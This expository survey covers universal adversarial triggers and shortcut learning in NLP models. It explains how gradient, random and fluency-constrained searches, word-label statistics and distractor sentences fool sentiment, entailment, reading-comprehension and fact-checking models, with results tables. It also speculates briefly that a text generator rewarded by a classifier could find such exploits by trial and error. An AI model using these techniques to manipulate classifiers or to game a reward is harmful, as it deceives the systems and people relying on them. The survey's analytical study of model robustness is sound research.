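Singla and colleagues also showed that an attacker who has the classifier can find triggers without real reviews. They began with the word "the" repeated and swapped words until the classifier was as confident as possible in a label, which produced strings full of words such as "captivating" and "artistry". They then searched for triggers on 300 of these artificial texts, whereas the ordinary method used 900 real reviews. One trigger found this way, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", cut accuracy on unfavourable reviews to 8.1%. A trigger found on real reviews, which also contained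 "hickenlooper", cut it to 7.9%.

It is less clear how easily someone could find a trigger without the gradients. Most random strings do little. Five random words reduced the accuracy of Behjati and colleagues' news classifiers by only about 5%. But someone could test many strings and keep the most damaging, as Song and colleagues did with 256 random candidates on the sentiment classifier.

| Three-word trigger | Accuracy on favourable reviews | Accuracy on unfavourable reviews |
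|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| Best of 256 random strings | 49.2% | 32.8% |
| Gradient search | 18.9% | 9.1% |

Trial and error achieved more than half of the gradient search's effect in only 256 attempts. This affects whether a model in training could find such inputs, because it also works by trial and error and makes far more than 256 attempts. But Song and colleagues' candidates were strings of unrelated words, which a model that has learned to write reviews would rarely produce.

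## Triggers for entailment and reading comprehension, and why they work

Wallace and colleagues also searched for triggers on two tasks that require a model to compare texts. In entailment, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In reading comprehension, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. The triggers for these tasks are easier to explain than "zoning tapping fiennes" because other researchers had already looked for regularities in the training data and the rules of thumb that models learn from them.

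### One word in front of a hypothesis

The entailment experiment used SNLI, a dataset of more than half a million sentence pairs. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, called the premise, and wrote three sentences about it, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", in that order.

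Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the hypothesis and left the premise unchanged. They searched for trigger words using the averaged gradients of two classifiers, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA). They left a third classifier, DA with ELMo embeddings, out of the search to test whether the triggers would transfer.

| True label | Added word | Accuracy of ESIM | Accuracy of DA | Accuracy of DA with ELMo |
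|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

The trigger "nobody" made DA label 99.4% of the entailed hypotheses as contradictions. It worked almost as well on the classifier that wasn't used in the search.

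Some of these predictions are not clearly wrong. A reader might take "nobody there are animals outdoors" as a clumsy denial, which would make "contradiction" a fair label. The neutral pairs are a cleaner test, because denying a claim that might be true produces another claim that might be true. The label should therefore stay neutral whether or not the reader takes "nobody" as a denial, but DA labeled 92% of these pairs contradictions.

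### Words that give the label away

A dataset artefact is an accidental link between a word and a label in the training data. Gururangan and colleagues trace the many artefacts in SNLI to the habits of people writing quickly. The easiest way to write a false sentence about a photograph is to say that nobody is there, or that the person in it is asleep. A true sentence can replace "dog" with "animal", and a possibly true one can add a purpose, such as earning money for a family. The word "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

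To measure the effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it could not judge entailment, but it labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69% with a neural network. They tested this approach on SNLI and nine other entailment datasets, and it beat the most common label on six of the ten.

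Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word $w$ goes with a label $c$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid w)}{p(c)}$$

The second form is easier to interpret because it compares the label's share of the word's appearances with the label's share of the whole dataset. PMI is zero if the two shares are equal, and positive if the label is more common when the word appears.

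Poliak and colleagues counted 52 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", and all 52 were contradictions. About a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so the PMI between "Nobody" and the contradiction label is $\log(1 / \tfrac{1}{3}) = \log 3$, or 1.10. Of the hypotheses containing "cat", 84% were contradictions, which gives a PMI of 0.92.

A word that appears only once, in a contradiction, would also score 1.10, although one appearance is weak evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore add 100 to the count of every word with every label. This lowers the score of the word seen once to 0.01, while a word seen 3,000 times, always in contradictions, still scores 1.04.

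Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI by this score and looked up ten trigger words for each label the attack targeted. All ten contradiction triggers were in the top 5%, as were eight of the ten neutral triggers, but only five of the ten entailment triggers were. The contradiction trigger "nobody" had the highest score of any word. The other five entailment triggers included "conspicuous" and "environments", which both ranked in the bottom third.

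They also ran the test in reverse, using words with a high PMI for contradiction as triggers. DA's accuracy on entailed hypotheses fell to 2.3% with "no" in front of them, 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". An attacker who has the training data can therefore find a strong trigger by counting words, without gradients or even a copy of the classifier. This also helps explain the transfer to the third classifier, which was trained on the same sentences.

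The same artefacts affect normal pairs. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly, and hard if not. A DA model scored 92.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones, and an ESIM model scored 92.6% and 71.3%. These gaps of more than 20 points suggest that the models relied on give-away words even in sentences not written to fool them, although the hard pairs may be harder in other ways too. Wallace and colleagues later attacked models of both designs.

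But both models still correctly labeled about 70% of the pairs that a classifier got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis, so they must also have been using the premise. The trigger "nobody" cut their accuracy by almost 90 points. The models do use the shortcut that the trigger exploits, but it misleads them far less often on text that people write than this drop suggests.

Finding this weakness doesn't require a gradient search. If a text-generating model were rewarded each time the classifier predicted "contradiction", its first few sentences containing "nobody" or "sleeping" would probably score well, and they would be good English.

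Having a language model write the data does not seem to remove the artefacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The telltale words it had learned from crowd workers' hypotheses predicted the labels of GPT-4's hypotheses even better.

### Why contradictions resisted

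No trigger lowered accuracy nearly as much on contradiction examples. The best ones lowered it by an average of 8 points on ESIM and 18 to 19 points on the two versions of DA.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the cause is another shortcut, word overlap. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis made entirely of the premise's words is an entailment about 96% of the time, so a classifier could learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. A trigger can't exploit this, because it is the same word for every pair and the premises differ. A fixed phrase can reduce the overlap, however, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, mention earlier researchers who did this by adding "and true is true" to every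 hypothesis.

This explanation, which Wallace and colleagues offer only as a suspicion, accounts for why triggers rarely change a contradiction to "entailment", but not why they also often fail to change it to "neutral". "Championship" made DA classify 98% of entailed hypotheses as neutral, whereas "joyously" did this to only 29% of contradictions. Perhaps many contradictions already contain a strong cue for that label, such as "sleeping", which the trigger has to outweigh.

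Word overlap is easy to exploit with ordinary sentences. Given "The dog chased the cat", a classifier that relies on overlap will accept "The cat chased the dog". McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from pairs that such a classifier would get wrong. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts, reports that a normally trained BERT model scored 85% on MNLI, a more varied successor to SNLI. On the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis does not follow, it scored only about 10%, though with large variation between training runs. Anyone who can rearrange a sentence can exploit this weakness, but a fixed trigger cannot.

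PMI cannot detect overlap, because it scores one word at a time and overlap is a relation between two sentences. When the training method in *UNMASK* corrected for single words with high PMI, accuracy on the same pairs rose to 40%. Correcting for a wider set of cues, including the relative length of the two sentences, raised it to 54%, again with large variation.

### Planting an answer in a paragraph

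The reading comprehension experiment used SQuAD, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The answer to each question is a phrase in the paragraph, and a model answers by predicting where that phrase starts and ends.

In reading comprehension, the attacker wants the model to return a particular wrong answer. Wallace and colleagues chose one for each of four types of question: "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when", "new york" for "where" and a short violent phrase for "why". They kept each answer fixed, searched for other words to put around it, and placed the resulting trigger before the paragraph. One trigger for "where" questions is "; into where : new york where people where where".

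The main target was BiDAF, a reading comprehension model from 2016. An attack counted as a success only if the model returned exactly the planted answer. The first two columns of results are baselines, one with the planted answer alone in front of the paragraph and the other with it placed among words with high PMI.

| Question type | Answer alone | Answer with high-PMI words | Answer with trigger words | Same trigger on QANet | Same trigger on BiDAF with ELMo |
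|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% |

The violent phrase almost never worked alone but succeeded on nearly a third of "why" questions with its trigger, so the words around the answer clearly matter. Transfer was uneven. The "why" trigger worked better on the ELMo model than on its original target, while the "who" trigger almost stopped working there.

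Wallace and colleagues then replaced the planted answers but kept the surrounding words, swapping "new york" for "los angeles", for example, and "donald trump" for "jeff dean". The new versions succeeded on 41% to 49% of questions, about as often as the originals. The surrounding words make any phrase of the right kind placed among them look like an answer to the model.

To find out what the frame resembles, the researchers computed a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each question type and the four words on either side of its real answers. Some trigger words scored very high. "Because" had the highest score among words just before answers to "why" questions, and "since" was near the top for "when" questions. Other trigger words, including "how" in the "who" trigger and "evergreen" in a "when" trigger, never appeared in those positions.

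The high-PMI column in the table is the SQuAD equivalent of the "tv" and "naked" test on SNLI. For each question type, Wallace and colleagues built twenty random frames from the ten highest-scoring words and kept the best. These frames helped with "who" questions, added little for "when" and "where", and failed completely for "why". Word associations explain only a small part of the effect in SQuAD, whereas counting words in SNLI worked almost as well as the search.

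Type matching explains more of the triggers' success. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave models only the first few words of each question and found that the models could often answer without the rest. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and then added the triggers. The attack on BiDAF then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions.

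"Who?" has no correct answer, so naming the person in the trigger is not exactly a mistake, but BiDAF did so every time, even in paragraphs that named other people. If the question type alone determined the answer, the trigger would also work every time with the full question. It worked about half the time for these three types, so the other words in the question must often have led the model to the right phrase.

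Shuffling the words around the answer weakened some triggers much more than others. This test used a second set of triggers, which Wallace and colleagues had found with two copies of BiDAF. The success rate fell from 43% to an average of 35% for the "where" trigger, from 34% to 28% for "who", from 39% to 21% for "when", and from 32% to 2% for "why". For "who" and "where", having the right words nearby seems to matter more than their order. The "why" trigger apparently depends on having "because" and a colon directly before the planted phrase.

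Every word deletion weakened the triggers against BiDAF, but some deletions strengthened them against the version with ELMo. Against that version, the shortened trigger "where new york where where where" succeeded on 51% of "where" questions, up from 31% before the cuts, and a shortened "why" trigger rose from 50% to 73%. Each trigger therefore seems to combine words that exploit a tendency the models share with words that fit peculiarities of the one model used in the search.

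### Readable distractors and free word sequences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang had already attacked SQuAD models with both readable and unreadable text. Their attacks are not universal, because the added text is different for each paragraph.

The readable additions are grammatical sentences that resemble the question but don't answer it. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. When Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

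A program drafts these sentences by changing the names, numbers and adjectives in the question so that it is about something else, picking a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and combining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then correct the grammar, and other workers reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer. In the main version of the attack, Jia and Liang tried up to five approved sentences on the model and kept the most damaging one. In a weaker version, they picked an approved sentence at random without testing it on the model.

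The unreadable additions are ten-word sequences with no grammar. The search starts with common English words and repeatedly replaces them with other common words or words from the question, keeping the replacements that most reduce the model's expected score. It doesn't use gradients, but it can require thousands of model queries for one paragraph.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over four models. F1 gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares words with the right one. The last column is the average of the figures that Jia and Liang report for each model when tested on additions chosen to fool one of the other three.

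| Addition to the paragraph | F1 on the targeted model | F1 on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| One approved sentence, picked at random | 43 | 43 |
| Worst of up to five approved sentences | 31 | 36 |
| Ten words, question words allowed | 7 | 51 |
| Ten words, common words only | 46 | not tested |

On a wider set of sixteen models, the worst approved sentence cut the average from 75 to 36.

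Unreadable text left a lower score than readable text, 7 against 31, but the comparison is uneven because the word search had thousands of attempts and the readable attack had at most five. On models that the search had not used, grammatical sentences were more effective, leaving an average score of 36, compared with 51 for free word sequences. Most of the unreadable text's extra strength came from fitting it to one model.

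Both kinds of text seem to exploit the models' tendency to look for an answer near words from the question. Without question words, the free sequences were slightly less damaging than a randomly chosen grammatical sentence. The models were also harder to fool when the original paragraph contained an exact phrase from the question, perhaps because the text around the correct answer then matched the question more closely than the added text did.

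The random sentence is the most important result for reachability because a writer could easily come across one like it. People and a simple program produced it without access to the model, and it is good English, yet it cut the average score by more than 40%.

The added sentences would not fool a careful reader. Jia and Liang gave the same questions to crowd workers, whose F1 score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random approved sentence. It fell to 79.5 with the worst of five, but much of that drop arises because keeping the worst of several attempts also picks up ordinary slips. Models chose words from the added sentence in 97% of their failures, compared with 27% for people.

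Jia and Liang also trained a BiDAF model on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score under the main attack rose from 35 to 70. When they used different fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph, the score fell to 39, barely above the 34 of a model without this training. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few names, but still relied on matching words.

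### Shortcuts or overconfidence?

These experiments suggest that many triggers expose shortcuts that models also use on ordinary inputs. The match between triggers and artefacts in SNLI is good evidence for this, as is the success of readable sentences in SQuAD. Another explanation is that neural networks assign high confidence to almost any input, including text unlike their training data. In that case, fooling a model with a nonsense input would reveal little about how it handles a sensible one.

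Shi Feng and Eric Wallace had studied this problem with colleagues in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), a year before they published the triggers. Their method, input reduction, uses the gradient to estimate how much each word supports the model's prediction. It removes the least important word and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same, even as the input loses its meaning. Triggers instead change the prediction by adding nonsense to the input.

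Reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.3 words, and reduced SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.5. For example, the model correctly answered the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with 78% confidence. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with 91% confidence.

Crowd workers did much worse with the reduced text. Their F1 score on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs fell from 76% to 28%. But they still chose the right label for 61% of contradictions, and their accuracy on neutral pairs barely changed, so some of the reduced hypotheses still contained useful information.

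Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence more than dataset artefacts. Ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about a meaningless input. They compare the reduced inputs to what image researchers call rubbish examples, such as pure noise that a classifier labels with high confidence. They propose training the model further so that it spreads its probability across the labels when it receives a reduced input. After this training, the average reduced SQuAD question had 5.0 words, and people found the reduced questions easier to answer. Accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

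That last result supports the view that some failures on nonsense are separate from performance on normal text. If a developer can correct a fault without affecting ordinary answers, the fault probably wasn't contributing much to them. The fix was only partial, since reduced SNLI hypotheses still averaged only 2.2 words.

Other details in the same experiments fit the shortcut explanation better. One paragraph describes where two American football teams practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The method removed "Broncos" first. The question was still nearly normal English, but a reader could no longer tell which team it was about. The model gave the same answer with about the same confidence. It had answered the full question correctly while giving little weight to the word that determined the answer, and it might well have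 given the same answer for the other team.

Feng and colleagues also passed 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses from one model to a second model with a different design, and 81% produced the same label. This agreement could come from patterns in the shared training data, which both models would have learned. Random quirks of one network would be unlikely to carry over so often.

The two explanations are compatible. An artefact can determine which label a stray word makes more likely, and overconfidence can explain why the model's confidence doesn't drop when the rest of the input makes no sense. How much each contributes depends on the trigger. Most of the effect of "nobody" and "tv" comes from artefacts, as the word counts show. "Evergreen" in a "when" trigger has no such link to an artefact, and a failure of that kind is poor evidence about how the model treats coherent text.

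### Shortcuts in current language models

The models in these experiments date from 2019 or earlier. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight newer language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, along with older classifiers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from entailment pairs, which often leaves a reader unable to work out the right label, and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. If guessing would score 33%, a model that scores 90% on intact pairs and 60% without nouns keeps 27 of its 57 points above chance, or 47%.

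Every system that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. ANLI has fewer give-away words because its makers asked people to write hypotheses that would fool a strong model. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same share on both (43% and 38%).

The models might have memorized MNLI from their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a new set of pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses in two styles. One followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels.

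| Performance kept by the language models | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs left | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cues. When words such as "not" and "never" were deleted instead, all seven models tested this way kept less of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. This is what one would expect if the models were using those words as cues, and memory can't explain it because the pairs were new. The comparison is imperfect because the hypotheses without cues were also longer and most pairs were checked by only one volunteer.

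With no words deleted, the same models scored 93% to 98% on the pairs without cues, so they can evidently judge entailment when no shortcut is available. The 2018 classifiers scored only about 70% on the hard SNLI pairs, although the new pairs were also easier overall. Because the study deleted words rather than adding triggers, it doesn't show whether any single word could reverse these models' predictions as "nobody" did in 2019.

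A model's success with missing text is also weaker evidence of a bad habit than it may seem, because a person who had to label a sentence without its nouns would also look for clues in the remaining words. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) make this case in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They gave twelve language models the answer options from multiple-choice exams without the questions, and all twelve beat random guessing. GPT-5 chose correctly 56% of the time on a set of school science questions.

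In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they eliminated false statements or tried to work out what the question had been. When a model guessed the science question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the original 83% of the time. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, although these samples passed several consistency checks. If the reasoning is accurate, much of the models' success came from knowledge and inference, the abilities the exam was meant to test.

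Better evidence comes from whole sentences that a model misreads. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained three OLMo 2 language models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. When the researchers kept the pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the models still gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time. Accuracy was only 40% to 51% when a sentence kept its original wording but had the pattern of a different subject area. The models had learned to rely on sentence structure, sometimes more than on meaning.

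Shaib and colleagues also give an example of a nonsense question, "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model replied "France". But in their controlled test, the models gave the expected answer to random words arranged in the familiar pattern only 13% to 24% of the time, far less often than to readable sentences with the wrong meaning.

Negation still causes errors in recent language models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they had without the "not", such as Madrid. They attribute the error to the negative word sometimes suppressing the original answer too weakly. The SNLI classifiers had the opposite fault, since one negative word could override everything else in the sentence pair. The newer error is easier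 to trigger, because the question that causes it is short, grammatical and clear.

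## Triggers made to read like ordinary English

The search that found "zoning tapping fiennes" did not require triggers to be readable. Song and colleagues built Natural Universal Trigger Search (NUTS), which can only return phrases from a text generator, and tested it against the older method on the same classifiers. The comparison roughly measures how much of a trigger's effect remains when the trigger has to look like language.

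### Searching through a text generator

NUTS uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress a sentence into a list of numbers and rebuild the sentence from that list. A third network, the generator, is trained to turn random numbers into lists that resemble those of real sentences. After training, the autoencoder's second network can turn the generator's lists into words.

The attack changes the noise vector and never edits the words directly. It starts from a random vector $n_0$, puts the resulting phrase in front of a batch of reviews, and measures how the classifier's loss on the true label responds to each number in the vector. Choosing a word is all-or-nothing and has no gradient, so Song and colleagues use a smooth approximation for that step. The vector then moves in the direction that raises the loss:

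$$n_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left[\, n_t + \eta \, \nabla_{n} \mathcal{L}(n_t) \,\right]$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the step takes the vector more than $\epsilon$ from $n_0$, $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ moves it straight back toward $n_0$ until it is $\epsilon$ away. Song and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10. A smaller $\epsilon$ leaves too few phrases to choose from. With a larger one, the search can reach vectors unlike any the generator learned from, and the phrases stop looking like English.

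They ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting vectors and got 256 candidate triggers. To choose one, they added the classifier's accuracy under the trigger to 0.05 times the trigger's average loss under GPT-2 (the logarithm of its perplexity), and took the lowest total. For eight-word triggers against favourable reviews, choosing by accuracy alone would have given an accuracy of 26.84% and a perplexity of about 6,600. The combined score gave 26.95% and about 940, so the more fluent trigger was almost as strong. It was still far from normal prose, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good".

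### What fluency cost

The table compares eight-word triggers on the sentiment classifier. The last two rows come from attacks without gradients.

| Eight-word trigger | Accuracy on favourable reviews | Accuracy on unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 82.57% |
| Unconstrained gradient search | 15.51% | 2.85% |
| NUTS | 26.95% | 8.55% |
| Best of 256 random word strings | 41.58% | 20.07% |
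| Best of 256 random phrases from the generator | 43.23% | 39.69% |

NUTS kept most of the unconstrained search's effect, lowering accuracy by 62 points on favourable reviews and 74 on unfavourable ones, compared with 73 and 80. Fluency may weaken triggers even less than these figures suggest, because the unconstrained trigger for unfavourable reviews begins "sunny vitality blessed", which sounds like praise. The gap was wider for shorter triggers. With three words, NUTS left accuracy on favourable reviews at 43%, compared with 19% for the unconstrained search.

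The last row is the most relevant to a model in training because its phrases came from a system that had learned to imitate real sentences, unlike the random strings in the row above. Trying 256 of these phrases achieved about three quarters of NUTS's effect on favourable reviews and more than half on unfavourable ones. On this small classifier, at least, trial and error could find weak spots using only roughly fluent text.

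Song and colleagues also report "no inherent tradeoff" between naturalness and success. Among the 256 candidate triggers against unfavourable reviews, accuracy and GPT-2 loss had a correlation of only −0.08. But all of these candidates came from the generator, and even the strongest was weaker than the unconstrained trigger. Among phrases that the generator can write, greater fluency doesn't seem to weaken the attack, but restricting the search to those phrases does.

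Crowd workers called 44.27% of the reviews with NUTS triggers natural, compared with 22.84% of those with the older triggers and 83.11% of the unaltered reviews. An online grammar checker found 12.5 errors per hundred words in the NUTS triggers, almost as many as the 15.6 in the older ones.

The NUTS triggers found on the LSTM classifier also transferred to a BERT classifier, which the search never used. They lowered its accuracy by 13.91 points on favourable reviews, from 92.86%, and by 51.19 points on unfavourable ones, from 91.15%. The large second drop suggests that the two classifiers had learned some of the same associations from the same reviews.

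### Reading the phrases

The eight-word trigger that made unfavourable reviews look favourable was "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents". It is more fluent than "zoning tapping fiennes" because most neighbouring words in it could appear together. But it has no subject, "a" does not fit "children", and it is unclear who is delivering what. The trigger for favourable reviews, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", is closer to a sentence but makes little more sense.

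"Deeply" appears in both the five-word and the eight-word trigger that push towards "positive", and "empty" appears in both of those that push towards "negative". Reviewers often use these words to praise or criticise ("deeply moving", "an empty film"), but they do neither in these triggers. Such words get past the list of banned sentiment words, and NUTS may work partly by using them where they express no opinion.

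One three-word trigger, "combined energy efficiency", is an ordinary phrase that cut accuracy on unfavourable reviews to 19.96%, but it makes no sense in front of a film review. A universal trigger is the same for every text, so to make sense everywhere it must be a remark that suits any review, such as "I saw this last week". NUTS does not search for such remarks.

The entailment triggers are easier to read. Adding "A man stabbed his son" before the hypothesis reduced an ESIM classifier's accuracy on entailed SNLI pairs from 89.76% to 0.03%. However, the added words also change the correct answer. A caption about two dogs running through a field entails that there are animals outdoors, but not that a man stabbed his son and there are animals outdoors. The classifier should therefore stop predicting "entailment", whatever causes the change, so the 0.03% is a poor measure of how often it was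 wrong.

### Triggers that change the right answer

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, studied this problem in fact-checking. They attacked a RoBERTa model (a successor to BERT) trained on FEVER, a dataset of short claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The model classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or insufficient.

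The ordinary trigger search returned many negative words, such as "nothing", "nobody" and "none". A reader may take such a word as a denial, as with "nobody" in SNLI, so "refuted" becomes a fair label for a claim that the evidence originally supported. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis that includes the same study, counts eight negation words among the 18 strongest triggers and suggests that these triggers succeed partly because they reverse the claim's meaning.

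Atanasova and colleagues therefore made the search preserve the claim's meaning when the trigger was added, while still fooling the fact-checker. Another model scored how similar the claim's meaning was with and without the trigger. The table gives the fact-checker's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of claims of each type it finds with how often its labels are right.

| Triggers | F1 on all attacks | F1 when pushing "supported" claims to "refuted" |
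|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | – |
| Ordinary search | 0.602 | 0.060 |
| Search that also preserves meaning | 0.763 | 0.702 |

About three fifths of the overall damage disappeared, and only one or two of the 18 strongest triggers were still negation words, so part of the original damage was probably not error. But the second objective also makes the search harder, so some of the lost damage may come from real errors that the search could no longer find.

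Adding a trigger word to a finished claim makes it ungrammatical. Atanasova and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 to write new claims that contained the trigger words and fitted the evidence. Human raters scored the quality of these claims at 4.48 out of 5 on average, and the fact-checker's performance fell by 24% to 38%.

But GPT-2 often wrote claims that did not have the intended label. When annotators labelled the claims, their labels matched the intended ones with an F1 score of only 0.589. The annotators also disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect. One of the claims, "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", is grammatical but almost impossible to check. If people cannot agree on the right label for a claim, a change in the fact-checker's verdict is weak evidence that it made a mistake.

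### Is it a mistake to believe an insult?

The 2019 experiments banned sentiment words to avoid this kind of doubt, but Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed them and looked for triggers that read like natural phrases. Their search keeps only word combinations that match common patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalises high perplexity under GPT-2. It found "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for favourable reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for unfavourable ones. They used the same film reviews and much of the same code as Wallace and colleagues, so their study, though more recent, tests a small classifier of the 2019 type.

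| Method | Accuracy on favourable reviews | Accuracy on unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Random sampling | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Gradient search | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Random sampling, readable phrases only | 9.0% | 27.1% |
| Gradient search, readable phrases only | 4% | 12.1% |

Against favourable reviews, random sampling did nearly as well as the gradient search, with triggers such as "pointless sooooo lifeless". The gap was wider for unfavourable reviews. The gradient search appears to have done better against favourable reviews when its triggers had to be readable, but a restriction can't improve the best trigger available, so the restricted and unrestricted searches probably differed in thoroughness. A simple guess would also have had some success, since "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy on favourable reviews to 37.8%.

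These label changes may not be errors. One attacked review begins "irredeemably disgusting garbage As surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph" and continues with praise. The text now contradicts itself, but the classifier has no "mixed" label and must judge the whole text, including the insult.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a set of methods for testing language models the way engineers test software. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should affect the verdict in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 34.6% of such tests in 2019 because its scores became noticeably more positive after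 an insult. "Zoning tapping fiennes" belongs in an invariance test, since it expresses no opinion. "Irredeemably disgusting garbage" belongs in a directional test, and a classifier that moves towards "negative" passes it.

The trigger may still have affected the classifier too much. It reversed the label on nearly all the favourable reviews, including some that gave specific reasons for their praise, and few readers would always let three words at the start outweigh everything after them. But the classifier did more than count insults. It correctly labelled a review that called a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still heartwarming, and Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that it gave more weight to whatever followed "but". Some of the reversals are probably mistakes, but identifying them would require people to label the combined texts, and the study measured only whether the classifier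 kept the original label.

Attributing the insult to someone else would remove the doubt about the right label. The review "My brother called it irredeemably disgusting garbage, but I loved it" is positive. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentences of this kind, such as "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional". Three commercial models and two research models got between 30% and 68% of them wrong. These sentences are short and easy to write, and their correct labels are not in dispute, so they are better evidence against a sentiment classifier than a phrase that flips 96% of reviews by insulting the film.

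### A test for a coherent exploit

An exploit made of coherent text must meet three conditions. A reader must be able to follow the whole text, including whatever the attacker added or changed. The correct answer must stay the same, and the classifier must go from giving that answer to giving a wrong one.

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is unreadable as English, and "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" is only somewhat better. Putting "nothing" in front of a supported claim can change the right answer. In 2017, Jia and Liang had already required that a person still judge the recorded answer correct after a distracting sentence was added. Their human-approved sentences are readable, leave the right answer unchanged and still fool the model. When Jia and Liang checked 100 of the resulting errors by hand, they found only one added sentence that a reader might take as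 an answer to the question.

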